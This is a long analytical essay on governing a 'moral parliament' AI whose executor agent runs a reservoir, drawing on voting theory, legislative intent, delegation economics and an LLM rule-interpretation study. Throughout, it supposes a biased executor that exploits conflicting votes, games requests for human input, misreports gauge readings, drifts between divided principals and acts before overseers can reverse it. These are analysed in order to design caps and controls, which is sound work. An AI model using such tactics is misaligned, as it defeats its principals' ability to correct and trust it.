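Bloc A expects drought but rejects the policy of cutting releases in response. Bloc C accepts the policy but doesn't expect drought. Both therefore have good reason to vote against a cut. The parliament rejects the cut by 65 votes to 35, even though it has accepted that drought is likely and that a likely drought calls for a cut.

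The executor has to disregard at least one of these majorities. If it follows the votes on the premises, it cuts the release, and if it follows the vote on the conclusion, it leaves the release at 50. It can cite real votes either way, so an executor that leans toward 70 can keep the higher release without disobeying anyone.

The delegates may not notice the contradiction. The policy could date from last year and the drought finding from this morning, with no vote on whether to cut the release. An executor that combines the two and makes the cut will look diligent, although 65 delegates would have opposed the cut.

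A designer can decide in advance whether the executor follows the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion, but each choice has a drawback. If the premises govern, delegates have a reason to vote insincerely. Bloc A could stop the cut by denying that drought is likely, which would lower support for that statement from 75 to 35 and leave the parliament with a forecast that most of its delegates disbelieve. If the conclusion governs, nobody gains by lying about the premises, but the executor may have no coherent reasons to guide it in the next case.

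The executor could also discard whichever vote had the smallest majority. Here that is the drought policy, with 60 votes. Discarding it would keep the release at 50 and leave the parliament without a drought policy. Discarding the drought finding instead would also keep the release at 50, but it might cancel an order for emergency water.

Many appellate courts require a majority for the outcome of a case but accept a plurality, the largest group even if it is under half, for the reasoning. Levmore asks why in *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities*. The practice suits a moral parliament, where delegates will often support the same act for different reasons. The delegates can also avoid some contradictions by tying policies to measurements instead of to beliefs they vote on. "Cut to 20 if inflow stays below 30 for ten days" needs only one majority, and a gauge then shows whether the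 condition holds.

### Whether a parliament intends anything

An executor may not be able to resolve all this by asking what the parliament really meant. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that such questions have no answer, because Congress is a "they", not an "it". He called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression".

The argument, as Doerfler sets it out, has two parts. First, majority preferences can be circular, as in Newberry and Ord's example of three equal blocs, and the outcome then depends on who set the agenda. Second, members can vote the same way for opposite reasons. One may support a policy because it will work, and another because it won't work but will provide political cover.

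Vote trading makes intent still harder to find. Doerfler cites an argument by the judge Frank Easterbrook that trades hide disagreement behind agreement on the record. This is a serious problem for a moral parliament, because much of its purpose is to let delegates trade votes. In Bostrom's example, the egoists vote for the donation only in exchange for something else. An executor that interpreted "donate" by asking what most of the donation's supporters wanted would give as little as the wording allowed.

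Many lawyers are skeptical of legislative intent. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds that several rival schools of interpretation share the premise that a large body has no intention about the hard questions that usually reach courts. But other scholars have defended legislative intent.

*Lost in Translation* (Lupia and McCubbins 2005) objects to Shepsle's use of Arrow's theorem. The theorem shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't show how often a method will fail. At the reservoir, for example, majority voting on the release never produces a cycle. The objection is a good reply to the claim that majorities are always incoherent, but it doesn't help with members who have different reasons, or with the drought votes.

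Some theorists hold that a legislature's intent is whatever a large enough share of its members intended, a view Tan (2024) argues for in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*. But if a bare majority is enough, the drought votes give the executor three intentions that it can't carry out together.

According to The New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, the legal theorist Richard Ekins holds that a group has an intention because its members coordinate in particular ways. He therefore doesn't add up individual intentions. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* explains that, on this view, legislators share a standing intention to make law by their procedures and form particular intentions around each proposal. This view gives the executor a reason to treat a motion as one joint plan, but it is less useful when the delegates have passed two conflicting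 plans.

Doerfler agrees that adding up individual intentions is the wrong approach. Two strangers on the same path both intend to walk through the park, but they aren't taking a walk together. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have left legal strategy to its general counsel. Members of Congress haven't agreed to treat a sponsor's views as their own, so Doerfler concludes that Congress intends to enact its texts and little else. Doerfler therefore recommends that interpreters treat intent as a useful fiction, reading a law as if a single author had written it and relying on context known to both lawmakers and the public.

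Doerfler's diagnosis suggests a remedy for a parliamentary AI, whose designer can supply the arrangement that Congress lacks. The delegates could agree in advance that a short explanation by each motion's sponsor counts as the parliament's own. The executor could then consult that explanation for the parliament's intent, although sponsors would gain some power over what votes mean.

### Testing two legal remedies on language models

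He and colleagues measured how much interpreters disagree and tried two ways of reducing it. They asked a group of interpreters whether some conduct complied with a rule, then computed the Shannon entropy of the answers, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of interpreters giving each answer. The entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half say yes and half say no. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

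The interpreters in the first experiment were five open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They judged chatbot replies from real conversations against 56 rules that He and colleagues adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one model dissented in 94% of them.

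One remedy is to tell the interpreters how to read the rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions based on principles that American courts use, and tested them on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table shows the average entropy without an instruction and with the instruction that worked best.

| Rule for the reply | No instruction | Best instruction | What the best instruction tells the reader |
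|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | A list excludes whatever it omits |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Every word adds some meaning |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | A list excludes whatever it omits |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or make the parts compatible (tied) |
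| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | Make the parts compatible |

The best instruction cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no single instruction was best for every rule. Telling the models to follow a rule's purpose reduced disagreement over assumptions about the user but slightly increased it over human control, from 0.64 to 0.66. Some instructions also created disagreement where the models had previously agreed. When He and colleagues counted this new disagreement, only one of the 12 instructions helped with the rule on humanity's benefit.

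Without instructions on how to read rules, all five models tended to read them broadly, by their purpose, although this varied by rule. So a designer who doesn't specify a reading method leaves the choice to the model's habits. An executor that reads broadly will interpret a mandate as permitting more than its words do.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One Qwen model judged each case 12 times, once under each reading instruction, while a smaller model proposed new wordings. On 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting, average disagreement for five rules fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Rewriting reduced disagreement much more than reading instructions did, though the interpreters were one model under different instructions rather than five separate models.

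Some of this agreement came from changing what a rule required. Under one original rule, the chatbot had to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the chosen revision only forbids it to promote or condone them. A reply that ignores torture satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with torture, so this difference probably explains much of the improvement. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the revision kept the original meaning.

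A cruder rewriting method turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match the rulemaker's intent, and they recommend human review.

The executor should therefore not rewrite its own mandate, even to make it clearer. A safer use of the method is to test a draft before the vote. A panel of models could judge several awkward cases under the draft, and the delegates could reword it wherever the panel disagrees. They should look at the worst disagreements as well as the average, because an average can hide a mandate that fails only in floods. He and colleagues formally aim to minimise disagreement in the worst case, but their experiments minimised an average. The models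 they used were also well behind today's best and judged only chat replies, so the exact numbers may not carry over to an executor.

### Choosing how to read the vote

Suppose the delegates vote to "release 50 this week, to keep the town dry". On Wednesday a storm starts to fill the reservoir, and releasing 70 would make it less likely to overflow into the town. The delegates won't meet again until Friday. The designer can give the executor at least five procedures for deciding what the vote requires.

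Under a literal reading, it keeps releasing 50. Literal reading is the easiest procedure for others to check and gives a biased executor the least discretion. It typically fails when the executor follows words in a case they don't fit, which here might flood the town. A literal reader can also exploit a loophole while complying with every word.

Interpreting the text by its stated purpose permits 70 and may save the town. However, it also permits 70 whenever a storm is forecast, and if the executor makes the forecasts, it can override the limit by predicting a storm. The stated purpose may also reflect only one side of a bargain. If bloc B accepted a ceiling of 50 in exchange for a concession elsewhere, an executor that considers only the town's safety breaks that agreement.

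An executor that consults recorded reasons can look for evidence of that bargain in the debate. Legal scholars have argued for decades about doing this with statutes. Lawrence Solan lists the objections: nobody enacted the record, its statements often conflict, and legislators may plant remarks in it to influence judges. This would be easier in a parliamentary AI, whose delegates can produce speeches with almost no effort. Bloc A could fill the record with statements that 50 is a minimum, and an executor that leans toward 70 could quote them.

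Bell argues on different grounds that legislative explanations deserve weight, because the legislature gave them publicly, whatever its members privately wanted. This favours a single official statement of reasons that the delegates approve together with the motion. They may not always approve one, since they can agree on 50 without agreeing why. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (Nourse, 2012) offers rules for reading the rest of the record, including one that later decisions about the text override earlier ones.

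A separate interpreter takes the decision away from the executor. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that small groups can settle their norms through discussion, while larger ones need an identifiable body to resolve ambiguities and fill gaps. It lists stability, clarity and neutrality among the qualities such a body needs, and adds that institutions for AI agents must work at the agents' speed. An interpreter that needs two days is no use if the executor must act sooner. Even a fast interpreter may gradually replace the delegates' decisions with its own. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes this danger as the interpreter becoming the law's "re-author".

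Returning the question to the delegates avoids that danger and is much easier for software than for Congress, because a designer can convene an extra sitting within minutes. It still takes time, and it lets blocs reopen old bargains. Bostrom's egoists, for example, could vote for the meaning of "donate" that costs them the least money.

It also depends on which questions the executor asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might indicate that its goals match its principal's, but warn that a count of its requests would be easy to game. An executor could ask about many trivial matters but not about the releases it cares about. It could also keep raising doubts about 50 until a tired parliament votes for 70.

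Because each procedure fails in a different way, the delegates will probably want to combine them, and they should vote on the order in which the procedures apply before a dispute begins. At the reservoir, the executor could follow the words literally while inflow stays within a range the delegates have set. Above that range, it could act on the stated purpose, up to a limit, but only if a separate forecaster confirms the storm. The same gauge reading could also automatically trigger a meeting of the delegates, so the executor doesn't decide whether to ask them.

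## Setting how much the executor may decide

Even when a vote is clear, the delegates must decide how far the executor may depart from it. Suppose they vote for a release of 50, which suits an average week, and then much more water arrives than usual. The executor reads the inflow sensors, so it has better information than the delegates about how much to release, but it is also biased toward larger releases. Holding it to 50 wastes that information, but if the delegates let it choose freely, its bias will also affect the release.

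Economists study this trade-off in delegation theory, where a principal picks the set of actions from which a better-informed agent may choose. The theory leaves out payment, so it suits an executor that has no use for money. If an agent does want money, the principal can also use payment to influence its choices. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a client who pays an agent a share of the value of its answers. Once the share passes a threshold, the agent switches from a cheap language model to a better one. Delegates who can't pay their executor have to rely on the limits in its mandate.

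### A fixed release, a free hand or a cap

The standard model has one principal. Bloc C can stand in for the parliament because majority voting gives C the figure it wants. C wants a release of 50 in an average week, but the best release varies with the inflow, so in a given week C wants 50 + s, where s is equally likely to fall anywhere between −R and +R. Only the executor sees s, and it wants 50 + s + b, where b is its bias. C's loss is the square of the difference between the actual release and 50 + s, so an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10.

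*A fixed release of 50* misses by s each week. C's expected loss is the average of s² between −R and +R, which is R²/3.

*Full discretion* means the executor releases 50 + s + b. It misses by b every week, so the loss is b². This beats a fixed release when b is below R/√3, or about 0.58R.

*A cap* lets the executor choose any release up to 50 + k. The cap binds only in weeks when s is between k − b and R, so moving it affects only those weeks. In the driest of them the release is b too high for C, and in the wettest it is R − k too low. Raising the cap slightly helps C in the wetter weeks and hurts it in the drier ones. These effects balance when R − k equals b, so the best k is R − b.

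Under that cap, the executor gets the outcome it prefers in a fraction 1 − b/R of weeks, and the loss in each of those weeks is b². In the remaining fraction, b/R, the error is spread evenly between b too high and b too low, so the average loss is b²/3. The average loss over all weeks is therefore b²(1 − 2b/3R).

The table gives C's expected losses when R is 30.

| Executor's bias | Fixed release of 50 | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
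|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 25 | 75 | 22 |
| 10 | 300 | 100 | 70 | 78 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | 60 | 222 |

The executor in the running example leans toward 70, so its bias is 20. Full discretion is then worse than a fixed release, and a cap at 60 is better than either. With a bias of 10, the loss from full discretion is only a third of the loss from a fixed release, and a cap improves on full discretion only slightly. Once the bias reaches 30, the best cap is 50. The executor would always release 50, so the delegates might as well fix the release at that amount.

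The delegates don't have to find the exact cap. With a bias of 20, caps of 55 and 65 each give a loss of about 230, close to the minimum. The delegates also don't need a more elaborate rule in this case. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, credits the economists Kováč and Mylovanov with showing that a cap is the best possible rule when the states are equally likely and the losses are squared.

R covers only what the executor knows and the delegates can't write into the mandate. Suppose an independent public gauge measures the inflow accurately enough to place the best release within 10 points. The delegates can then vote for a formula tied to the gauge, which lowers R from 30 to 10. The formula alone gives a loss of about 33, and an executor with a bias of 20 should get no discretion. A better public gauge can therefore replace much of the executor's discretion.

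This works only if the executor doesn't control the gauge. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) describe a theory of US law in which Congress supplies the rule and the president only finds the facts that trigger it. They think this theory ignores how much discretion presidents actually receive. At the reservoir, an executor that reads the only gauge would in effect have full discretion, because it could report inflow as 20 points too high.

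### When a simple cap falls short

*Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a test by the economists Alonso and Matouschek for whether the best mandate is an unbroken range. For each inflow level, the designer takes the executor's preferred release, subtracts the average release the principal wants across inflows at or below that level, and multiplies the difference by the probability of such an inflow. If the result curves upward as inflow rises, the best mandate allows a single release or an unbroken range. For the reservoir, the result is (s + R)²/4R + b(s + R)/2R, which curves upward.

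The test can fail when the executor faces a few distinct situations. Jia gives an example with two states, which can be adapted to the reservoir. Half of all weeks are normal, with a best release of 50, and half bring a flood, with a best release of 80. The executor always wants to release 20 more than the best amount. If the mandate permits only 50 and 91, the executor chooses 50 in a normal week, because it wants 70 and 50 is slightly closer to that than 91. In a flood it wants 100 and chooses 91. The average loss is about 61. The best cap is 80, which gives an average loss of 200 because the executor releases 70 in every normal week.

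The gap in the permitted range prevents small self-serving departures but still allows a large response to a flood. Such a gap could suit an executor with a normal mode and an emergency mode. It would be awkward where conditions change gradually, because in a mildly wet week the executor would have to release either too little or far too much.

The delegates may also not know how likely each inflow is. Jia studies a principal who knows only the average state and wants the best guarantee against the worst distribution with that average. The principal should draw the cap by lottery, tell the agent the result and let it choose freely below the cap. Any single cap does badly against some distribution, and the lottery hedges against this. A larger bias makes the caps lower on average and more spread out. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't know how likely the states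 are and an agent whose bias changes with the state. Again, choosing the mandate at random does as well as any possible scheme.

A parliamentary AI could easily run such a lottery, and unlike the pretended lottery in Newberry and Ord's voting rule, it doesn't depend on deceiving anyone. But its purpose is to protect a principal who doesn't know the distribution. Jia points out that if the principal does know it, no lottery over caps can beat the best single cap, so delegates with decades of inflow records probably don't need a lottery.

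Squared losses make the delegates averse to risk, but the reservoir results don't depend on this. If the loss is plain distance instead, it is 15 under a fixed release, 20 under full discretion and about 13 under a cap, and the best cap is still 60. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) likewise finds that surprisingly few results in the field depend on risk aversion.

According to Bendor and Meirowitz, many more results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the principal picks. That is doubtful here, because engineers may know what a release of 50 does to the riverbank and have little idea what 90 does. The harm from an upward bias would then be greater than the model predicts, because the bias also pushes releases into the range that people understand least.

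### Picking an executor that shares the delegates' aims

In the table above, the best cap falls by one point for each extra point of bias. Political scientists call the general rule the ally principle: other things being equal, a principal gives more authority to an agent that shares its preferences. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) says that theories of delegation in public law universally assume this principle, but that it fails in many real cases.

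Some exceptions to the principle matter for a parliamentary AI. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* models delegation to an institution whose members disagree, and concludes that hierarchy alone is enough to undercut the principle. An executor built from a lead agent and several sub-agents is such an institution. If the sub-agents add 10 to every release the lead agent orders, delegates who want 50 do better with a lead agent that aims for 40. The delegates therefore need to measure the bias of the whole executor, not just that of the lead agent.

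Another exception is that an agent that shares the delegates' beliefs exactly may not make the effort to check them. If the delegates are nearly sure of a dry week, an equally sure executor won't spend computing time on a detailed forecast. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) shows that a principal can do better with an agent who is less certain in advance, because that agent considers more actions worth investigating. This result concerns beliefs, so it gives the delegates no reason to want an executor with different values.

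The principle also weakens when there are few possible states. In the two-state reservoir, a mandate that permits only 50 and 80 gives C what it wants from any executor with a bias below 15, so an executor with a bias of 14 is as good as one with a bias of 5. Anesi and Seidmann (2009) prove in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* that for intermediate biases the ally principle can fail for small changes in bias. They also show that the best mandates approach those of the standard model as the number of states grows, so the principle is a fair guide for a reservoir with continuously varying inflow.

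### One executor with several principals

A divided parliament can't use the ally principle to decide whose ally to choose. Suppose all three blocs adjust to the inflow by the same amount, so that A wants 80 + s and B wants 20 + s. In extreme weeks A will want a larger release than the gates allow and B will want a negative one, but their losses are still easy to calculate. Each column gives the expected loss under one possible mandate, with R at 30 and the executor leaning toward 70.

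| Bloc | Delegates | Fixed release of 50 | Cap at 60 | Full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,200 | 722 | 100 |
| B | 35 | 1,200 | 1,522 | 2,500 |
| C | 25 | 300 | 222 | 400 |

Moving from a fixed release to full discretion cuts A's loss from 1,200 to 100 and raises B's from 1,200 to 2,500. A will think the executor is finally managing the water properly, while B will look at the same releases and think it has stopped obeying. A designer therefore can't measure faithfulness by asking the blocs how satisfied they are, or by averaging their answers.

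The blocs can at least decide how much discretion to grant the executor. A wants no cap, B wants a cap of 20 and C wants a cap of 60. C's preference lies between the other two, and each bloc's loss rises steadily as the cap moves away from its favourite, so a cap of 60 wins a majority against any other cap.

Bargaining may change that result. Raising the cap from 60 to 70 would cut A's loss by 322 and raise C's by only 28, because C's loss hardly changes near its best cap. Lowering it to 50 would cut B's loss by 411 and raise C's by only 39. Either of the larger blocs can therefore offer C a concession on another issue that benefits C far more than the change in the cap hurts it. A moral parliament is meant to allow such trades, but the resulting cap may depend more on an unrelated bargain than on how well the executor behaves.

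When several principals share one agent, economists call the arrangement common agency. In the usual models, each principal offers the agent its own rewards, and the principals compete for the agent's effort. Delegates who vote on a single mandate avoid part of this competition, but only if no bloc can also influence the executor privately. If A could send the executor forecasts or requests between sittings, A could obtain the higher releases it failed to win in the vote. A designer can prevent this by having the executor take instructions only from the parliament as a whole.

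Even then, the executor can exploit disagreement among its principals. Epstein and O'Halloran explain how this happens in the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to overturn an agency's rule by law. The agency can move policy to any point from which no change would please all three. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift.

Whether the reservoir's executor can drift depends on the majority needed to correct it. Under a simple majority rule, B and C have enough votes, with 60, to reverse a release of 70. If a correction needs two-thirds of the votes, they don't, and no release between 20 and 80 can be reversed. Designers may want high thresholds to protect minorities, but a high threshold for correcting the executor also makes it easier for the executor to drift.

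The same problem can arise under simple majority once the executor handles more than one matter. If it releases 70 and also gives priority to repairing the turbines that C cares about, C may decide not to join B in correcting it. The executor has then built a majority for a package that no one voted for.

Epstein and O'Halloran argue that a legislature can avoid much of this drift by writing a narrow range into the law instead of relying on its power to overturn decisions later. Their example is a law that keeps agricultural price supports between 60% and 90% of a standard called parity. A cap of 60 in the reservoir's mandate works similarly. If the executor exceeds it, a reviewer can find a breach without waiting for B and C to form a new majority.

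### How much discretion legislatures give

Political scientists have tested whether real legislatures behave as the theory predicts. Epstein and O'Halloran coded 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of its main provisions that gave discretion to the executive. They then reduced that share according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, spending limits, required reports and rights of appeal. For example, a law that delegates in 10 of its 40 main provisions starts at 25%, and having 7 of the 14 constraints halves its score to 12.5%.

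The average law delegated in 28% of its provisions and scored 18% after the reduction. Only nine laws scored above 50%, and 25 scored zero, including several large tax acts whose details members of Congress wanted to control themselves. The top-scoring laws were mostly on defence, health and the environment. Half of the laws set time limits on the powers they granted, but only 12% required Congress to approve the agency's decisions before they took effect.

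Discretion was about four points lower, roughly a fifth of the average score, when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, as the ally principle predicts. Discretion was higher in complex subjects. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity by the number of hearings the responsible committees held. This finding also fits the model, since a cap of R − b loosens as R grows.

They also found more delegation when the committee that handled a bill was further from its party's mainstream. They compare the choice to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. A company with a poor in-house option has more reason to buy. Similarly, if delegates could get forecasts only from a committee that bloc B controls, blocs A and C might prefer to trust the executor.

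These are correlations, and the index is crude because it counts every provision equally, whether it concerns a mailing date or the power to draft soldiers. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, used agencies' regulatory records and text searches and found some delegation in more than 99% of major laws from 1947 to 2016. Epstein and O'Halloran had found none in 25 of 257 laws, probably because they worked from published summaries, which can leave out small grants. Clouser McCann and Shipan also found that the average law now delegates to more agencies than it once did.

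Many grants are also broad. In *A database to track the administrative state like never before*, Pacific Legal Foundation classifies 37% of the more than 56,000 delegations in federal regulations as general grants of power. The foundation wants to rein in such grants.

Comparing the level of detail in a tax act and a conscription act mixes the effect of politics with the effect of the subject. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, reduced this problem by collecting every bill the states enacted over two years that affected recipients of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They found that the level of detail depended on divided government, divided legislatures, how professional the legislature was, and whether it could veto agency decisions. Huber and Shipan's *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems* (2002) extends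 the test to 19 parliamentary democracies.

Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of anonymous student notes, reports that Huber and Shipan measured a law's detail by counting its words and treated longer laws as leaving less discretion. According to the notes, they predict that legislators will leave an agency less discretion when they have more capacity to write detailed laws, and more when they have other ways to control it. If that holds for software, delegates that can easily draft long mandates will tend to leave the executor less discretion, and they can safely leave it more if they have a reliable reviewer.

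These findings are better evidence of how principals behave than of how they should. In Epstein and O'Halloran's theory, legislators delegate when it helps them win re-election, a motive that an AI's delegates don't have. The findings on conflict and complexity probably still apply to an AI, because they concern what each side knows and wants, but the finding that Congress keeps control of tax law probably doesn't, because it depends on members rewarding supporters with tax breaks.

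### An executor whose bias nobody knows

The calculations so far assume that the delegates know the executor's bias, but they usually won't if the executor is a learned agent. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) treats a language model's alignment as a hidden characteristic, like the quality of a used car, which a buyer can't see before the purchase. This looks like a serious objection to setting a cap of R − b, because the delegates can't calculate the cap without knowing b.

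The model can accommodate this objection by treating the bias as random. If the bias is unrelated to the inflow, the expected loss under full discretion is the average of b², which equals the square of the mean bias plus its variance. Suppose the executor is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 20. The mean is 10 and the variance is 100, so the expected loss under full discretion is 200, twice the loss with a known bias of 10.

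When the bias b is uncertain, the argument for the best cap still works with the average of b² in place of b². If the executor never leans downward, the best cap is R − √(mean² + variance) above the centre, using the mean and variance of b, as long as even the most biased executor would sometimes choose a release below the cap. In the example, the cap falls from 70 to about 66, and the loss under it is 124 instead of 78. Uncertainty about the bias therefore makes the best cap tighter, even when the expected bias stays the same.

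The executor could also be biased in either direction. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) studies a voter who writes a constitution without knowing which politician will govern under it. The politician's bias is zero on average, but its size and direction are unknown. Laussel and Long show that the best constitution sets both a floor and a cap on the politician's choices. The permitted range widens as the state of the world becomes less certain, and narrows as the politician's bias becomes less certain. They assume throughout that the voter is less certain about the world than about the politician.

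Suppose the executor at the reservoir is equally likely to have a bias of +20 or −20. Its average bias is zero, but giving it full discretion produces an expected loss of 400, compared with 300 for a fixed release and 222 for letting it choose any release between 40 and 60. Evidence that a model has no bias on average is therefore not enough to justify giving it full discretion.

Kaltenpoth and Müller suggest that adopters of language models use benchmarks, adversarial tests and developers' documentation to learn more about this hidden characteristic. In the reservoir example, if a perfect test revealed whether the bias was 0 or 20, the delegates could leave an executor with no bias uncapped and cap one with a bias of 20 at 60, for an average loss of 111. Without the test, they would use a single cap, and the average loss would be 124. The single cap already provides most of the protection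 in this case, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a test.

The assumption that bias is unrelated to the inflow is harder to defend. A learned agent may behave well in ordinary weeks, for which its designers have plenty of data, and less predictably in a flood. Its knowledge is also most useful to the delegates in a flood, so they have the most reason to give it wide discretion when they know least about how it will use it. They could set a separate cap for each range of inflow and loosen each one only after the executor has built up a record in that range. The cap for rare floods would then stay tight for a long time, and the delegates would have to accept that it will sometimes hold the release too low.

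## Limiting what the executor gains by acting first

A cap limits how far the executor may depart from a vote, but it doesn't undo what the executor has already done. By the time the delegates meet, the executor's act is the status quo, and they need enough votes to change it. An executor can therefore gain by acting first even if nobody gave it any discretion.

Political scientists developed this idea to explain the power of US presidents. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, point out that presidents have always made some law alone, through executive orders and similar directives, for example to desegregate the military and to intern Japanese Americans.

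### Why the first move tends to last

Moe and Howell regard the US Constitution as an incomplete contract that leaves the limits of presidential power vague. Presidents run the government from day to day, know more about it than Congress does, and can act without notice. If they act where their authority is unclear, Congress has to respond or accept the result. Responding normally means getting a law through committees, both chambers and a possible veto, and the president needs to stop it at only one of those stages.

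Presidents also get help from legislators who like the result. Moe and Howell argue that members of Congress judge an order mainly by its effect on their own constituents, and rarely by its effect on the power of Congress. Every member benefits if Congress defends its power, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Bloc A is in a similar position at the reservoir. If the executor releases 70 after a vote for 50, A immediately gets more of the water it wants, while all three blocs share the harm of a weaker parliament.

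The theory predicts that presidents estimate what Congress will tolerate and usually stay within that limit. They have less freedom when an action needs new money, because then they must get Congress to act, which is much harder than preventing it from acting.

Delegates in a parliamentary AI should be able to reverse their executor's actions more easily than Congress can reverse the president's. They can choose and replace their executor, whereas Congress can't hire the president or set the terms of the job. Because they are software, they can also meet within minutes, and they don't need a second chamber. But they still disagree with one another, and that alone can prevent them from reversing what the executor has done.

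### Which releases survive

Suppose the executor sets a release without a vote, and the delegates then decide whether to change it. The release stays in place unless an alternative wins enough votes to replace it.

If a simple majority can reverse the executor at no cost, only 50 survives, because it is the figure that majority voting produces.

Now suppose each delegate considers reopening the matter as bad as moving the release 10 points further from the figure they want, perhaps because the debate takes time from other business. A delegate will then support a change only if it brings the release more than 10 points closer to that figure. If the executor releases 60, bloc C can gain at most 10 points by returning to 50, so it won't support a change, and B can't win alone. At 61, C would gain 11 points and join B. The same reasoning applies below 50, so any release from 40 to 60 stands.

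In the earlier example of bureaucratic drift, the two-thirds rule protects any release from 20 to 80, because A and B are the only pair with enough votes to change it, and they want to move it in opposite directions.

| Votes needed to reverse | Cost to each delegate | Releases that survive | What an executor leaning toward 70 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 51 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
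| 51 | 20 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 61 | 0 | 50 to 80 | 70 |
| 67 | 0 | 20 to 80 | 70 |

A threshold of 61, slightly stricter than a majority, lets the delegates correct an executor that favors low releases but not one that favors high releases. A and C can still raise a low release, but B and C are one vote short of lowering a high one.

The US president's veto works much like the last row of the table. If the executor could veto a correction and the delegates needed two-thirds to override it, the executor could keep the release at 70 even if 60 delegates wanted it lower. A designer should therefore give the executor no say in whether its own actions are reversed.

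A high threshold for reversal protects the executor more when the blocs are further apart. If A wanted 60 and B wanted 40, the 67-vote rule would protect only releases from 40 to 60. If everyone wanted 50, it would protect only a release of 50. Disagreement among the delegates and high thresholds for reversal therefore give the executor more freedom, even if no one has granted it discretion.

### What a late reversal can't recover

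A successful reversal still leaves the executor with whatever it gained in the meantime. Suppose it holds the release at 70 for three months before the delegates restore 50 for the rest of the year. The yearly average is then 55, so the executor has kept a quarter of the 20-point increase it wanted. The delegates could bring the average back to 50 by releasing about 43 for the remaining nine months. But that wouldn't bring back the water already released, and it would leave people downstream with too little water after too much.

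In January 2025, the Army Corps of Engineers, which operates many US dams, opened the gates of two dams in California after President Trump ordered federal agencies to "maximize" water deliveries in the state. The Corps began reviewing what it could release on 29 January and was opening the gates by the next evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Water officials knew that opening dams to meet Trump's wishes was ill-advised* (2025), officials knew that the water couldn't go directly to Southern California, where Trump wanted it. Local managers told Ag Alert (*'Frustrated' and 'confused'*) that they had an hour's notice of the plan, although the Corps usually coordinates releases days or weeks ahead.

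Their objections still had some effect. The Corps reduced the planned flow before opening the gates and cut it again the next day. About 2.5 billion gallons left the reservoirs, less than half of the 5.2 billion Trump had announced. Local agencies steered the water into basins where it soaked into the ground, so it wasn't all wasted, but it was no longer in the reservoirs for the summer growing season. The case shows how little a legislature can do when an executor acts this quickly, although the Corps was following a president's order and not defying its principal. Several members of Congress asked why the water was leaving, but Congress had no time to vote on the release.

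### The ratio of acting speed to deliberating speed

If delegates need a day to respond, an executor that makes one decision a minute will make 1,440 decisions before they can, or 60 if they need an hour. The number of decisions matters most when each has its own lasting effect, as a transfer of money may. An executor that pays contractors, for example, could send hundreds of irreversible payments during one debate.

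At the reservoir, the length of the delay matters more than the number of decisions, because water doesn't leave faster when the executor thinks faster. One day at 70 raises a week's average from 50 to about 52.9, while one hour raises it to only 50.1. Making both the executor and the delegates ten times faster would reduce the water lost before a reversal, but an executor making payments could still send as many payments before a reversal as it could at the original speed.

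Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns that AI agents working for the US government could act too quickly for courts to stop them. People would then have to seek remedies after the harm, when remedies are harder to obtain and may be inadequate. The argument concerns future systems, and the article does not measure how much faster agents act than their overseers.

Without a measurement, a designer can make a rough estimate from the parliament's procedure. If 100 delegates spoke one at a time in up to three rounds, as in AgentCity, and each speech took one response from a language model, a debate would take up to 300 responses. An executor that used the same model and needed one response per action could act up to about 300 times before the vote. If each of the three blocs had a single speaker, the debate would take at most nine responses. A designer can therefore reduce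 how often the executor acts before the vote by shortening the debate, but this also reduces the deliberation and bargaining that a moral parliament exists to provide.

### How often legislatures reverse executives

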